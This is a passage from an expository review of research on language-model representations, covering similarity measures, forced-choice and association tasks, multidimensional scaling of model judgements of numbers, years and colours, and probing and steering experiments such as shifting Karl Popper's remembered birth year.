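Gröger and colleagues found the measures coming apart when they compared image models with language models. Earlier work had reported that more capable models represent the world more alike. But global scores also rise when networks have more coordinates relative to the number of items, and when researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, repeated the whole search for the best layers, and counted only what exceeded a threshold set by the shuffled scores:

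calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between a standard global score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores how far apart the neighbours are, whereas the other scores are global and depend on the size of distances. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores the size of distances. It takes the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, and measures the share of links that two models have in common. This share still rose with capability after the correction. The trend weakened when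 the links also had to match in length, and it weakened in the same way for neighbours.

It is useful to distinguish which items are related from how far apart they are, but the new measure is less global than it sounds. The shortest network connecting all the items always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the network's links.

### Forced choice and free association in eight models

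Psychologists infer how a person represents words from the person's choices and associations. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested how well that inference works in eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They used 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million trials.

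In the forced-choice task, the model was given a cue word with up to 16 other nouns and had to pick the two most closely related to it. Each cue had 313 trials, which together included every other noun in the vocabulary exactly once. In the free-association task, the model was given only the cue and wrote five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue with random sampling. Both tasks gave a little over 600 usable responses per cue.

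The researchers entered the responses in a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response word. Some words are popular responses to everything, so they replaced each count with a score for how much more often the response occurred than its overall popularity would predict:

score = max(0, log [P(cue, response) / (P(cue) × P(response))])

The behavioural similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows. "Cat" and "dog" count as similar if the model gives the same responses to both, even if it never picks one as a response to the other.

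They compared these similarities with centred cosines between hidden states. They also compared them with two older sources of word vectors, FastText and BERT, and with a "consensus", the average hidden-state similarity in the seven other models. The table gives averages over models, layers and ways of extracting the hidden states.

| Compared with the hidden states | Correlation over all pairs | Overlap of 5 nearest words | Overlap of 200 nearest words |
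|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | – |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Over all word pairs, forced choice agrees with the hidden states much better than free association does, but among the five nearest words the two methods do about equally well. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the overall gap to how sparse the free associations are, and their counts support this. In free association, a cue attracted only about 22 different words out of the roughly 18,600 each model produced. If responses were random, two cues would share an average of 0.03 words, compared with about 74 in forced choice. Real associations overlap more than that, but many pairs of cues must still share no words and get a similarity of exactly zero. Free association can therefore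 identify a word's closest relatives but can't show whether "violin" is nearer to "tax" or to "gravel". Forced choice gives some information about such pairs because the model must pick two of 16 words even when all are poor matches.

The researchers say forced choice recovers about 58 percent of the consensus's alignment with the model (0.43/0.74). Measured by explained variance, it recovers about a third. The consensus also has an advantage over the behavioural data because it comes from hidden states extracted with the same prompts.

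### Predicting similarities for new words

A correlation of 0.43 doesn't show that a model's choices reveal anything specific to that model. All eight models learned from similar text, and any of them would put "cat" near "dog". To find out what the choices add, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the hidden-state similarity of each pair of words with a ridge regression:

similarity = b₀ + b₁ FastText + b₂ BERT + b₃ consensus + b₄ forced choice + b₅ free association

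They fitted it on pairs drawn from 80 percent of the words and tested it on pairs drawn from the other 20 percent, so no word appeared in both. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9 percent of the variance on the new words. With both kinds of behaviour added, the figure was 58.7 percent. (Forced choice by itself added 2.2 points, slightly more than the two together, which is possible on new words because a weak extra predictor can make predictions worse.)

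So behaviour accounted for only about 4 percent of the variance that the other predictors left unexplained. Most of what we can learn about a model's hidden states from its forced choices is also true of the other models. Not all of the remaining variance is specific to the model, because the consensus averages over every layer of the other networks while the regression predicts one layer at a time. Features peculiar to a layer therefore count as unexplained too. Some gains were larger than the average, such as the 15.9 points that behaviour added for Gemma-2-9B with hidden states averaged over natural sentences.

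Centring affects this result more than most. Without it, the gain from forced choice drops from 2.2 points to 0.4.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest using forced choice to study closed models, whose hidden states are unavailable. But if a closed model resembled these eight, the average of some open models would be a better guide to its hidden states than its own choices would. It is unknown whether the strongest closed models resemble these eight.

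Another of their tests seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained a classifier to tell which of the eight models had produced a cue's pattern of similarities to 1,000 other cues. It was right 99.96 percent of the time with forced choice and 58.7 percent with free association, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Forced-choice behaviour clearly differs between models, but those differences need not reflect how the models' hidden states are arranged. A classifier can exploit any regular difference, such as one model's responses being more alike across cues in general. Each set of candidates also appeared in only one order, so a preference for words early in the list, whatever their meaning, would affect the choices.

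### Why the best layer moves from 30 to 72 percent of depth

The researchers extracted each noun's hidden state in four ways. In one, they averaged it over 50 sentences from the web. In the other three, they took it from a single fixed prompt, which was either the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" or the instructions for one of the two tasks, without any candidate words. Agreement with forced choice peaked about 30 percent of the way through the network with the fixed prompts and at about 72 percent with the averaged sentences.

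Their explanation is that averaging mixes a word's senses and topics and so dilutes the signal from the word itself. A fixed prompt gives every noun the same context, and centring removes much of that context's effect. Natural sentences differ from noun to noun. The 50 sentences for "bank" might be about loans and rivers, and the average would keep traces of both.

This fits the weaker agreement in the early and middle layers, where the correlation was 0.31 with averaged sentences and 0.47 with fixed prompts. It doesn't fully explain why agreement is stronger in the later layers. Those layers may have separated the word's meaning from its context, but the study didn't test that.

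The task instructions don't seem to work by preparing the model specifically for forced choice. The free-association instructions gave the same average correlation with forced choice as the task instructions did, 0.46, and the question about meaning gave 0.43. Agreement with FastText and BERT also rose with the fixed prompts.

Averaged sentences are sometimes the better method. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared them with the same question about meaning and found that the averages gave the best probes for human ratings and other properties of words. Their probes also kept 80 to 90 percent of their best score over large parts of the network. When scores vary that little, the position of the peak is weak evidence of where a network represents meaning.

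### Agreement with people

Researchers also compare models with human judgements of similarity. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), by Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, used 2,539 triplets of words. For each triplet, at least 17 people had said which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The average person agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time.

The researchers tested 32 small and mid-sized models in two ways. They measured which of two words had the higher centred cosine with the third word at each layer, and they asked the instruction-tuned models directly. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human majority.

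| Instruction-tuned model | Hidden states, best layer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |

The models' answers improve greatly with size, while the scores from their hidden states hardly change. The researchers chose the best layer using the same triplets they scored it on, which favours the hidden states a little, but with so many triplets this could hardly explain a gap of 36 points. The smallest models apparently contain information about similarity that their answers don't reflect. Their answers may be biased towards one position, as Mistral's were with pairs of digits. Such a bias would give a score of about 50 percent, close to Llama-3.2-1B's score. The log-probabilities for both orders would show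 whether it is hiding the information.

In larger models, agreement in the answers can probably exceed agreement in the hidden states, although Linhardt and colleagues raise the possibility that the hidden states set an approximate upper limit. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B was right 91 percent of the time when asked to choose the better of two transcripts, but only 78 percent when the choice came from distances between its embeddings. Cosine similarity is only one simple way of reading hidden states, and it can miss information that the model uses.

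The paper's title comes from a triplet on which people and models disagree. Most people say that "meow" is closer to "cat" than "rat" is, but in the hidden states of every pretrained model, "rat" is closer. People also match "dryer" with "lint", while the models match it with "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues cautiously suggest that people sometimes match words by association where the models match them by type.

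If a model's activations placed "rat" closer and the model also answered "rat", both would differ from the human choice but match each other. Activations and answers can also match people equally often without always matching each other. The hidden states and answers of Qwen-2.5-7B each matched the human majority on 79 percent of triplets, but their errors could have been on different triplets. Based on these totals alone, the two could have agreed on anywhere from 58 to 98 percent of triplets.

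Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, measured agreement with people using only the models' choices. They collected 35,000 triplet answers from each of 77 open models, used each model's answers to arrange 128 objects in a space, and compared that space with one built from human judgements. They avoided activations because there is no general way to decide which part of a network to compare across model families. Instruction tuning was among the best predictors of agreement. The number of parameters had limited influence after they accounted for other properties, but some of those properties, such as layer width, also grow with model size.

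The "representations" in this study are therefore summaries of what the models choose. Such a summary can be very misleading about a model's hidden states. For example, Qwen-2.5-0.5B's answers matched people's less than half the time, although its hidden states matched people's answers on 80 percent of triplets.

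## Recovering scales from similarity judgements

Studdiford and colleagues arranged 128 objects in a space using only the choices that models made. Psychologists developed methods like this because they could record people's judgements but not their internal representations. *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering* (Shepard, 1980) describes computer methods that use the similarity of every pair of items to arrange the items as points in a space or as a tree. Researchers now apply the spatial version, multidimensional scaling (MDS), to language models. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

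### From ratings to a map

Suppose a model rates the similarity of A and B at 0.8, B and C at 0.7, and A and C at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting each rating from 1 gives dissimilarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Since 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the three items fit exactly on a line, with A at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 0.5. If the rating for A and C were 0.6, the items would form a triangle, which needs two dimensions. If it were 0.4, no arrangement of points would fit in any number of dimensions, because the direct distance from A to C would be greater than the distance through B.

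Real ratings rarely fit perfectly, so a computer looks for the positions that minimise the total squared error, called the stress:

stress = Σ (dissimilarity of i and j − distance between points i and j)²

In the impossible case above, the best positions are 0, 0.23 and 0.57, which spread the error evenly over the three pairs. A common variant, nonmetric MDS, fits only the order of the dissimilarities. With three items, the order constrains the positions very little, because many arrangements produce the same one. A thousand items have 499,500 pairs, and the order of their dissimilarities constrains the positions tightly.

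### Judgements that are not distances

MDS assumes that dissimilarities behave like distances, which obey three rules:

distance(A, A) = 0

distance(A, B) = distance(B, A)

distance(A, B) + distance(B, C) ≥ distance(A, C)

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgements can break these rules. People judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky explained such asymmetries by treating each item as a set of features:

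similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features of a only) − β × (features of b only)

Suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a total weight of 5, those that only North Korea has 2, and those that only China has 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 1.2 = 2.8, and that of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.6. Because α is larger than β, the first country's unshared features count for more, so the similarity is lower when the country with more of them comes first.

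The third rule is the triangle inequality. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba (geographically) and Cuba is similar to Russia (politically, in 1977), but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky did not consider this a refutation, because a rating scale may have no fixed zero. For example, dissimilarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 violate the inequality, but adding 0.1 to each gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, which fit on a line.

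A test therefore needs a rule that converts similarity to distance. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, use a law that Shepard proposed, in which similarity equals exp(−distance). The triangle inequality then becomes

s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C)

The choice of rule matters. The ratings 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 fit on a line when we subtract them from 1, but they violate this inequality because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is more than 0.5. Yearsley and colleagues tested 431 people on triplets of countries or everyday things and report that people can violate the inequality. However, they had rescaled the ratings from 1–9 to 0–1, and a similarity of 0 corresponds to an infinite distance. Someone who gives Jamaica and Russia the lowest rating therefore violates the inequality if they rate both other pairs in the triplet even slightly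 higher.

### The order of items in the prompt

A prompt has to mention one item first, so a model's similarity ratings can also be asymmetric. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from an experiment by Tversky and Gati, on a scale from 0 to 20. They presented each pair in both orders and used three wordings and four sampling temperatures, which gave 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature.

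They looked for settings with a significant asymmetry in the same direction as humans that disappeared when one prompt contained both orders. They report nine, but their table lists eight. At their 5 percent threshold, about five of the 96 settings would show a significant asymmetry by chance, and the smallest p-value in the table is 0.017. These results are weak evidence that the models share the human asymmetry. GPT-4, for example, showed it with the original wording at only one of the four temperatures.

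Researchers usually average the ratings from the two orders before making a map. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 then look the same as two ratings of 0.7, so averaging hides any asymmetry without removing its cause. It is safer to report the difference between the orders first.

Asking a model which of two words is closer to a third avoids the need for a rating scale, but the order of the two words can still affect the answer. In the word triplets that Linhardt and colleagues used, the word most people chose comes first 70 percent of the time. A model that always picked the first word would agree with the majority 70 percent of the time in the original order and 30 percent in reverse. Linhardt and colleagues randomised the order and found that this made a large difference only for the smaller Qwen models.

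### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They averaged the two orders and tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The first is numerical:

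numerical distance = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

If x is the smaller number, this equals 1 − x/y, so it depends only on the ratio. It amounts to Shepard's exponential law applied to a logarithmic number line. The second is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the fewest characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Marjieh and colleagues divided each distance by its largest value and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity.

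| Pair | Numerical distance | Edit distance | Numerical similarity | String similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 0.005 | 3 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 199 and 999 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

A model that gave string similarity a weight of 30 percent would rate the similarity of 199 and 200 at 0.70 and that of 199 and 999 at 0.34. The model would rate 199 as more similar to 999 than to 200 only if the string weight were raised above 54 percent.

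The researchers also wrote the numbers as int(199) or str(199), Python notation for a whole number and a piece of text. The table shows the share of variance in the ratings that the distances explained, averaged over the six models.

| Context | Both distances | Numerical alone | Edit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

Edit distance added 12 percentage points beyond numerical distance in the plain context, 8 with int() and 21 with str(). Context therefore changes how much string similarity contributes, but even int() does not remove its contribution. In base 4, which is much rarer in text, edit distance alone predicted the ratings of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B better than numerical distance did.

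The string component does not necessarily mean that the models treat numbers as text. Levy and Geva's digit code, which places each digit on a circle, would also make 199 and 999 similar, because they share two digits. The two explanations differ on how similar 199 is to 299 and 699. Edit distance treats both as equally far from 199, but the digit code would put 299 closer, because 1 is closer to 2 than to 6 on the circle.

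Replacing the numerical distance with the plain difference |x − y| lowered the explained variance from 73 to 57 percent. But this change removes both the logarithm and the exponential, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the numbers are spaced.

Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict numerical distance and edit distance from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the rating. The numerical probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The string probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. Some overlap is inevitable because the two distances correlate at 0.27 over the tested numbers. But if the string probe's errors were unrelated to numerical distance, its output would correlate with that distance at only about 0.65 × 0.27 = 0.17. The two kinds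 of similarity are evidently hard to separate at this point in the network.

MDS turned the numerical probe's output into an orderly number scale, but the researchers had trained the probe to produce distances that form such a scale. Also, a hidden state at the end of the prompt represents the pair of numbers the model is about to rate, so it doesn't directly show how the model stores either number.

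They also tested a practical choice in which, for example, a user needs a compound at 785 parts per million and has test tubes at 685 and 791. The 791 tube is much closer, but 685 shares two digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37 percent of such cases, Llama-3.1-70B in 11 percent and GPT-4o in 0.02 percent. With five-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 47 percent of the time. These errors can't all be attributed to string bias, because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, and the experiment had no comparison in which the wrong tube was just as far off but shared no digits with the target.

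### Years and the present

Years are numbers too, but people may judge them by how long ago they were. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of all pairs of years from 1525 to 2524, then repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year". They compared three distances: edit distance, the difference between logarithms, and a new one that measures years from a reference point R, which they fixed at 2025:

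same side of R: d = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

opposite sides of R: d = log|R − i| + log|R − j|

Under this formula, 2015 and 1925 are log(100/10) = 2.30 apart, while 1825 and 1725 are only log(300/200) = 0.41 apart. Years become more alike the further they are from the present. Near R, the formula behaves oddly. It puts 2024 and 2026 at the same point because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

The reference distance fitted best in six of the twelve models, but in one of those it explained less than 4 percent of the variance. Li and colleagues also estimated the reference year without the formula, by finding where neighbouring years received the lowest similarity ratings. The estimate was relatively clear for five models. The table shows these estimates and how much variance each distance explained.

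| Model | Estimated reference year | Years: logarithmic | Years: reference | Numbers: logarithmic | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2010 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2012 | 54% | 63% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2020 | 28% | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2011 | 48% | 45% | 71% | 41% |

A good fit for the reference distance is weak evidence of a sense of the present, since for GPT-4o it fitted plain numbers better than years. The change between the tasks is more informative. In the first three models, the logarithmic distance was clearly better for numbers and the reference distance was better for years. (From 1525 to 2524 a logarithm is almost a straight line, so here the "logarithmic" distance mostly means even spacing.)

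Past and future years could also separate because the first digit changes at 2000. But then similarity between neighbouring years would be lowest at 2000, and none of the five estimates falls there.

Li and colleagues looked for neurons that responded much more strongly when the same digits followed "Year" than when they followed "Number". Depending on the model, 0.67 to 1.71 percent of the neurons they examined met their criteria, mostly in middle and late layers. In several of the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further into the past or future. Li and colleagues did not consider how activity varied from year to year when selecting the neurons, so the selection did not create this pattern.

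To test for compression, they fitted the activity with a logarithm:

activity = α × log|2025 − year| + β

The best result, in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, explained 76 percent of the variance for past years. But it was selected from many layers, and without fits of other curves it can't show that the rise is specifically logarithmic.

In probes of the hidden states before the rating, the Qwen models' logarithmic distance was easiest to decode in early layers and their reference distance in later ones. Logarithmic distance then became harder to decode near the final layers. In the larger Llama models, the two distances were about equally easy to decode by the final layers. The researchers describe this as a progression from numerical value to a more abstract orientation in time.

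### Could year frequency explain the pattern?

Some years appear in text much more often than others, and how often a number appears can affect a model's answers. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time when the list had 30 letters and 17 percent of the time when it had 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

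Efficient coding could link the spacing of years to their frequency, as it could for numbers. If mentions of a year fell in inverse proportion to its distance from the present, and noise were constant, the version of the theory that maximises information would predict a scale that is logarithmic in that distance. A peak in the frequency of years would be enough to produce this scale, even if the network had no notion of "now". Future years would also seem alike because they are rarely mentioned, and the models did give pairs of future years higher similarity than pairs of past years.

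Li and colleagues accept that training text contributes to the pattern. They computed cosine similarities between years in three embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and found that distant years clustered there too. The reference distance explained 52 to 64 percent of the variance, although edit distance explained slightly more in one of the three models. This is indirect evidence about the text, because embedding models are trained networks. The study did not count how often each year appears in the text, so frequency remains a plausible explanation.

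Setting the date to 1900 in the prompt would help to distinguish the accounts. The reference point should move towards 1900 if it is tied to the present, but stay where it is if it reflects training frequencies.

### Colour, pitch, emotion and taste

Similarity ratings from a model trained only on text can reproduce the colour wheel. Ku and colleagues show an MDS map of GPT-4's ratings in which colours form a circle. GPT-3's similarity ratings for musical tones fell as the interval grew but rose again at the octave, as people's do. A helix captures both effects, because each turn brings a tone back above the one an octave lower. For models also trained on images, *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports that maps of the larger models' judgements have axes that line up with human perceptual dimensions.

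In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) looked for such maps inside four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" and computed cosine distances between the hidden states at the last token, rather than asking for ratings. They then compared each layer's distances and MDS map with human data.

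For colour, the match with people started weak, peaked in the early or middle layers and then faded, though in Qwen-3-4B it recovered briefly before fading again. Tones formed an arc that was clearest in the middle layers. The arrangement of emotions held up better through the later layers. Taste gave a good overall map at its peak, but individual distances matched people's less well and the results varied erratically from layer to layer.

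The colour and pitch results are less surprising than they seem, because the prompts specified both with numbers. Colours appeared as codes such as #9B081A, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, and tones appeared as frequencies such as "261.63 Hz". A model could produce an arc for pitch by arranging the frequencies only by numerical size, without using any information about sound. The early rise may also come partly from the choice of the last token, whose hidden state can represent the whole colour only after it has collected information from the earlier digits of the code.

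In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared models' hidden states for human-written colour descriptions, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens. Their score runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical similarity patterns. On samples of 122 English descriptions, it peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 in five text-only models. In three of them, the peak was at the input to the first layer.

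With names, most of the models' colour structure seems to come from the words themselves. Descriptions with a basic colour term such as "green" or "red" scored 0.31 to 0.41 at their peak, and those without one scored at most 0.10. The embedding of "green" already reflects how people use the word, whereas the model has to work out a colour from a numerical code.

In both studies, the match fades in later layers. Loyola and colleagues report a drop of about 80 percent by the final layer on their larger datasets, but the drop was between 33 and 65 percent in the samples of 122. They suggest that late layers give more weight to features that help to predict the next word. Similarity scores can also fall when other information grows and the colour information stays the same. Some of the colour information does seem to become harder to decode, because linear probes for properties such as warm or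 cool also did worse in late layers. Mistral-7B's probe was 96.7 percent accurate at layer 6, so a colour distinction can be easy to decode even when the similarity score is low.

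## When a measured representation drives behaviour and when it does not

The probe that separated warm colours from cool ones in Mistral-7B was very accurate, but this doesn't show that Mistral uses the information when asked about a colour. Researchers have four main ways to connect a measured representation with a model's answers.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
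|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with answers | Compares the quality of the code with accuracy across models | Better codes go with better answers | Whether both depend on something else, such as the training data |
| Prediction of errors | Uses hidden states to predict which questions a model gets wrong | The code carries information about individual answers | Whether hard questions simply harm both |
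| Intervention | Changes a hidden state and compares the effect with control changes | The change is enough to alter the answer | Whether the model normally relies on that part of the state |
| Training | Trains the network towards a different code | The training alters the answers | Which of the resulting changes is responsible |

Intervening on a representation is the most direct test of whether it drives behaviour. Training changes much more of the network at once, so its results are harder to interpret. Several of the codes described earlier have passed this test to some degree, including digit circles, helices, character counts and stored confidence.

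### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger when only one of them is in scientific notation. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got 50 to 70 percent of these questions right, although they made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 8,000 questions to read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the question. It was right on 93 to 99 percent of 1,600 new questions.

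| Model | Probe | Answers | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with a probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
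| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The probes outperformed the models' answers by an average of 39 percentage points, partly because the probes were trained on 8,000 labelled questions while each model saw one worked example. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions brought the answers to within 5 points of the probes.

The worked example also distorted some of the answers. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in it, Llama-2-7B switched from always choosing one position to always choosing the other. Its score of 50.8 percent is therefore almost no evidence of how well it can compare numbers. (Yuchi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 first chose the second position because the right answer came second in the example, but in the prompt as printed the right answer comes first.) GPT-4.1, a larger closed model from 2025, scored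 94 percent, and the swap barely affected it.

A classifier can accurately identify the larger of two numbers, a and b, even if the model has not compared them. If the final hidden state holds log a on one axis and log b on another, a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 computes log a − log b. However, the researchers also trained a regression to read log(a/b) from the same state, and in four of the seven models the classifier handled close pairs much better than the regression did. The states in those four models probably contain the outcome of a comparison as well as the two sizes.

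The models may also lack a fully shared scale for the two notations. A probe trained on both kinds of number explained more than 99.8 percent of the variance in their logarithms. But a probe trained only on ordinary decimals explained 56 percent for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34 percent for ordinary decimals. Given thousands of examples, a probe can learn to combine two partly separate codes, which the model may never have needed to do.

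Across models, the probe accuracies in the table correlate only weakly with the accuracy of the answers (rank correlation 0.32). Llama-2-7B, for example, has the second-best probe but the second-worst answers. Yuchi and colleagues found a strong correlation with answer accuracy when they averaged probe accuracy over the first three layers, where the probes are still inaccurate. They suggest that later layers can make better use of a magnitude that is available early. This is plausible, but there are only seven models, and the two with the best answers are both based on Qwen. Any other difference between Qwen and the rest could produce the same correlation.

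Predicting errors within one model avoids this problem, because the same network gives all the answers. But the classifier's mistakes predict the models' mistakes poorly, because the classifier stayed accurate as the numbers got longer while the models' answers got worse.

Štefánik and colleagues had more success with arithmetic. In Llama 3.2 3B, their probes for the correct result were more accurate when the model went on to answer correctly. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model about to write a wrong number is likely to represent that number in its later layers, and a probe for the right number will then fail whatever caused the mistake.

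### Training with a probe loss

Yuchi and colleagues tried to show that the link is causal by adding the classifier's error to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises:

total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the classifier

This raised the average accuracy from 91.6 to 94.8 percent. Half of the average gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell slightly. The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers.

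The experiment shows that the extra loss helped, but this could happen for other reasons. The classifier was trained on the same question as the model, using the last token of the prompt, nine tenths of the way through the network and close to where the answer emerges. The extra loss therefore gave the model a second training signal for the same task at almost the same place. Fine-tuning could adjust attention throughout the network, so this signal may have improved how the model represents the two numbers, how it compares them, or how it turns the comparison into an answer.

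The researchers also tried a loss aimed at the sizes of the numbers, which tests their explanation more directly. It did not improve the answers, perhaps because the probes could already recover the sizes very accurately. An equally strong loss for an unrelated property of the numbers would be another useful control.

Even with such controls, someone would have to intervene on the trained model to find out which change mattered, and Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not. This matters because, in the earlier experiment on line breaks, most of the improvement came from changes outside the helix that the training had targeted.

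### Changing Karl Popper's birth year

Directions that encode quantities can change a model's output even when the quantity is a remembered fact. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places for each of several properties, such as birth year, population and elevation. They used partial least squares to find directions in the hidden states at each name that vary with the model's answers. Seven directions explained 91 percent of the variance in birth years.

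To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, they pushed the hidden states along one direction at a time, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows the model's answers to "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for two of the directions. Strengths of 1 and −1 correspond to the ends of the range in the training data.

| Strength of the push | First direction | Fifth direction |
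|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 (correct) | 1902 (correct) |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

How well a probe fits is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the output. The first direction is most closely related to the answers, but pushes along the fifth gave more orderly changes. The rank correlation between push and year was 0.98 for the fifth direction and 0.91 for the first. Elevation was the hardest of six properties to decode, with 43 percent of the variance explained, yet pushes along its direction had one of the most consistent effects, with an average correlation of 0.88 over 100 new places. Longitude was easy to decode, but its correlation was only 0.55, partly because longitude wraps around at 180 degrees.

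Rank correlations can also be high when the changes are crude. In one sequence with a rank correlation of 0.98, shifting the model's representation of the German town of Zittau towards a larger population moved the answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, roughly the population of China, and then to 7.5 billion, roughly that of the world.

The pushes had large side effects. A push along the birth-year direction also changed the death years the model gave, with a correlation of 0.68. Some side effects are reasonable, since a person born later will usually die later. Averaged over all properties, the correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general direction for "small" and "large", with the question determining which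 property it applies to.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, and shifted the hidden state at the second name along a birth-year direction. This changed more answers than shifting it along a random direction. The difference was smaller for questions about latitude, where Llama's accuracy was close to chance. But the measure counts every changed answer, including changes the wrong way, so it shows that the birth-year direction affects the comparison, not that the model uses it correctly.

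In all three models, the effect disappeared about halfway through the network, probably because later tokens had already copied the relevant information from the name. Changing the name's hidden state after that point would not change those copies.

### Early and late layers in Cacioli's test

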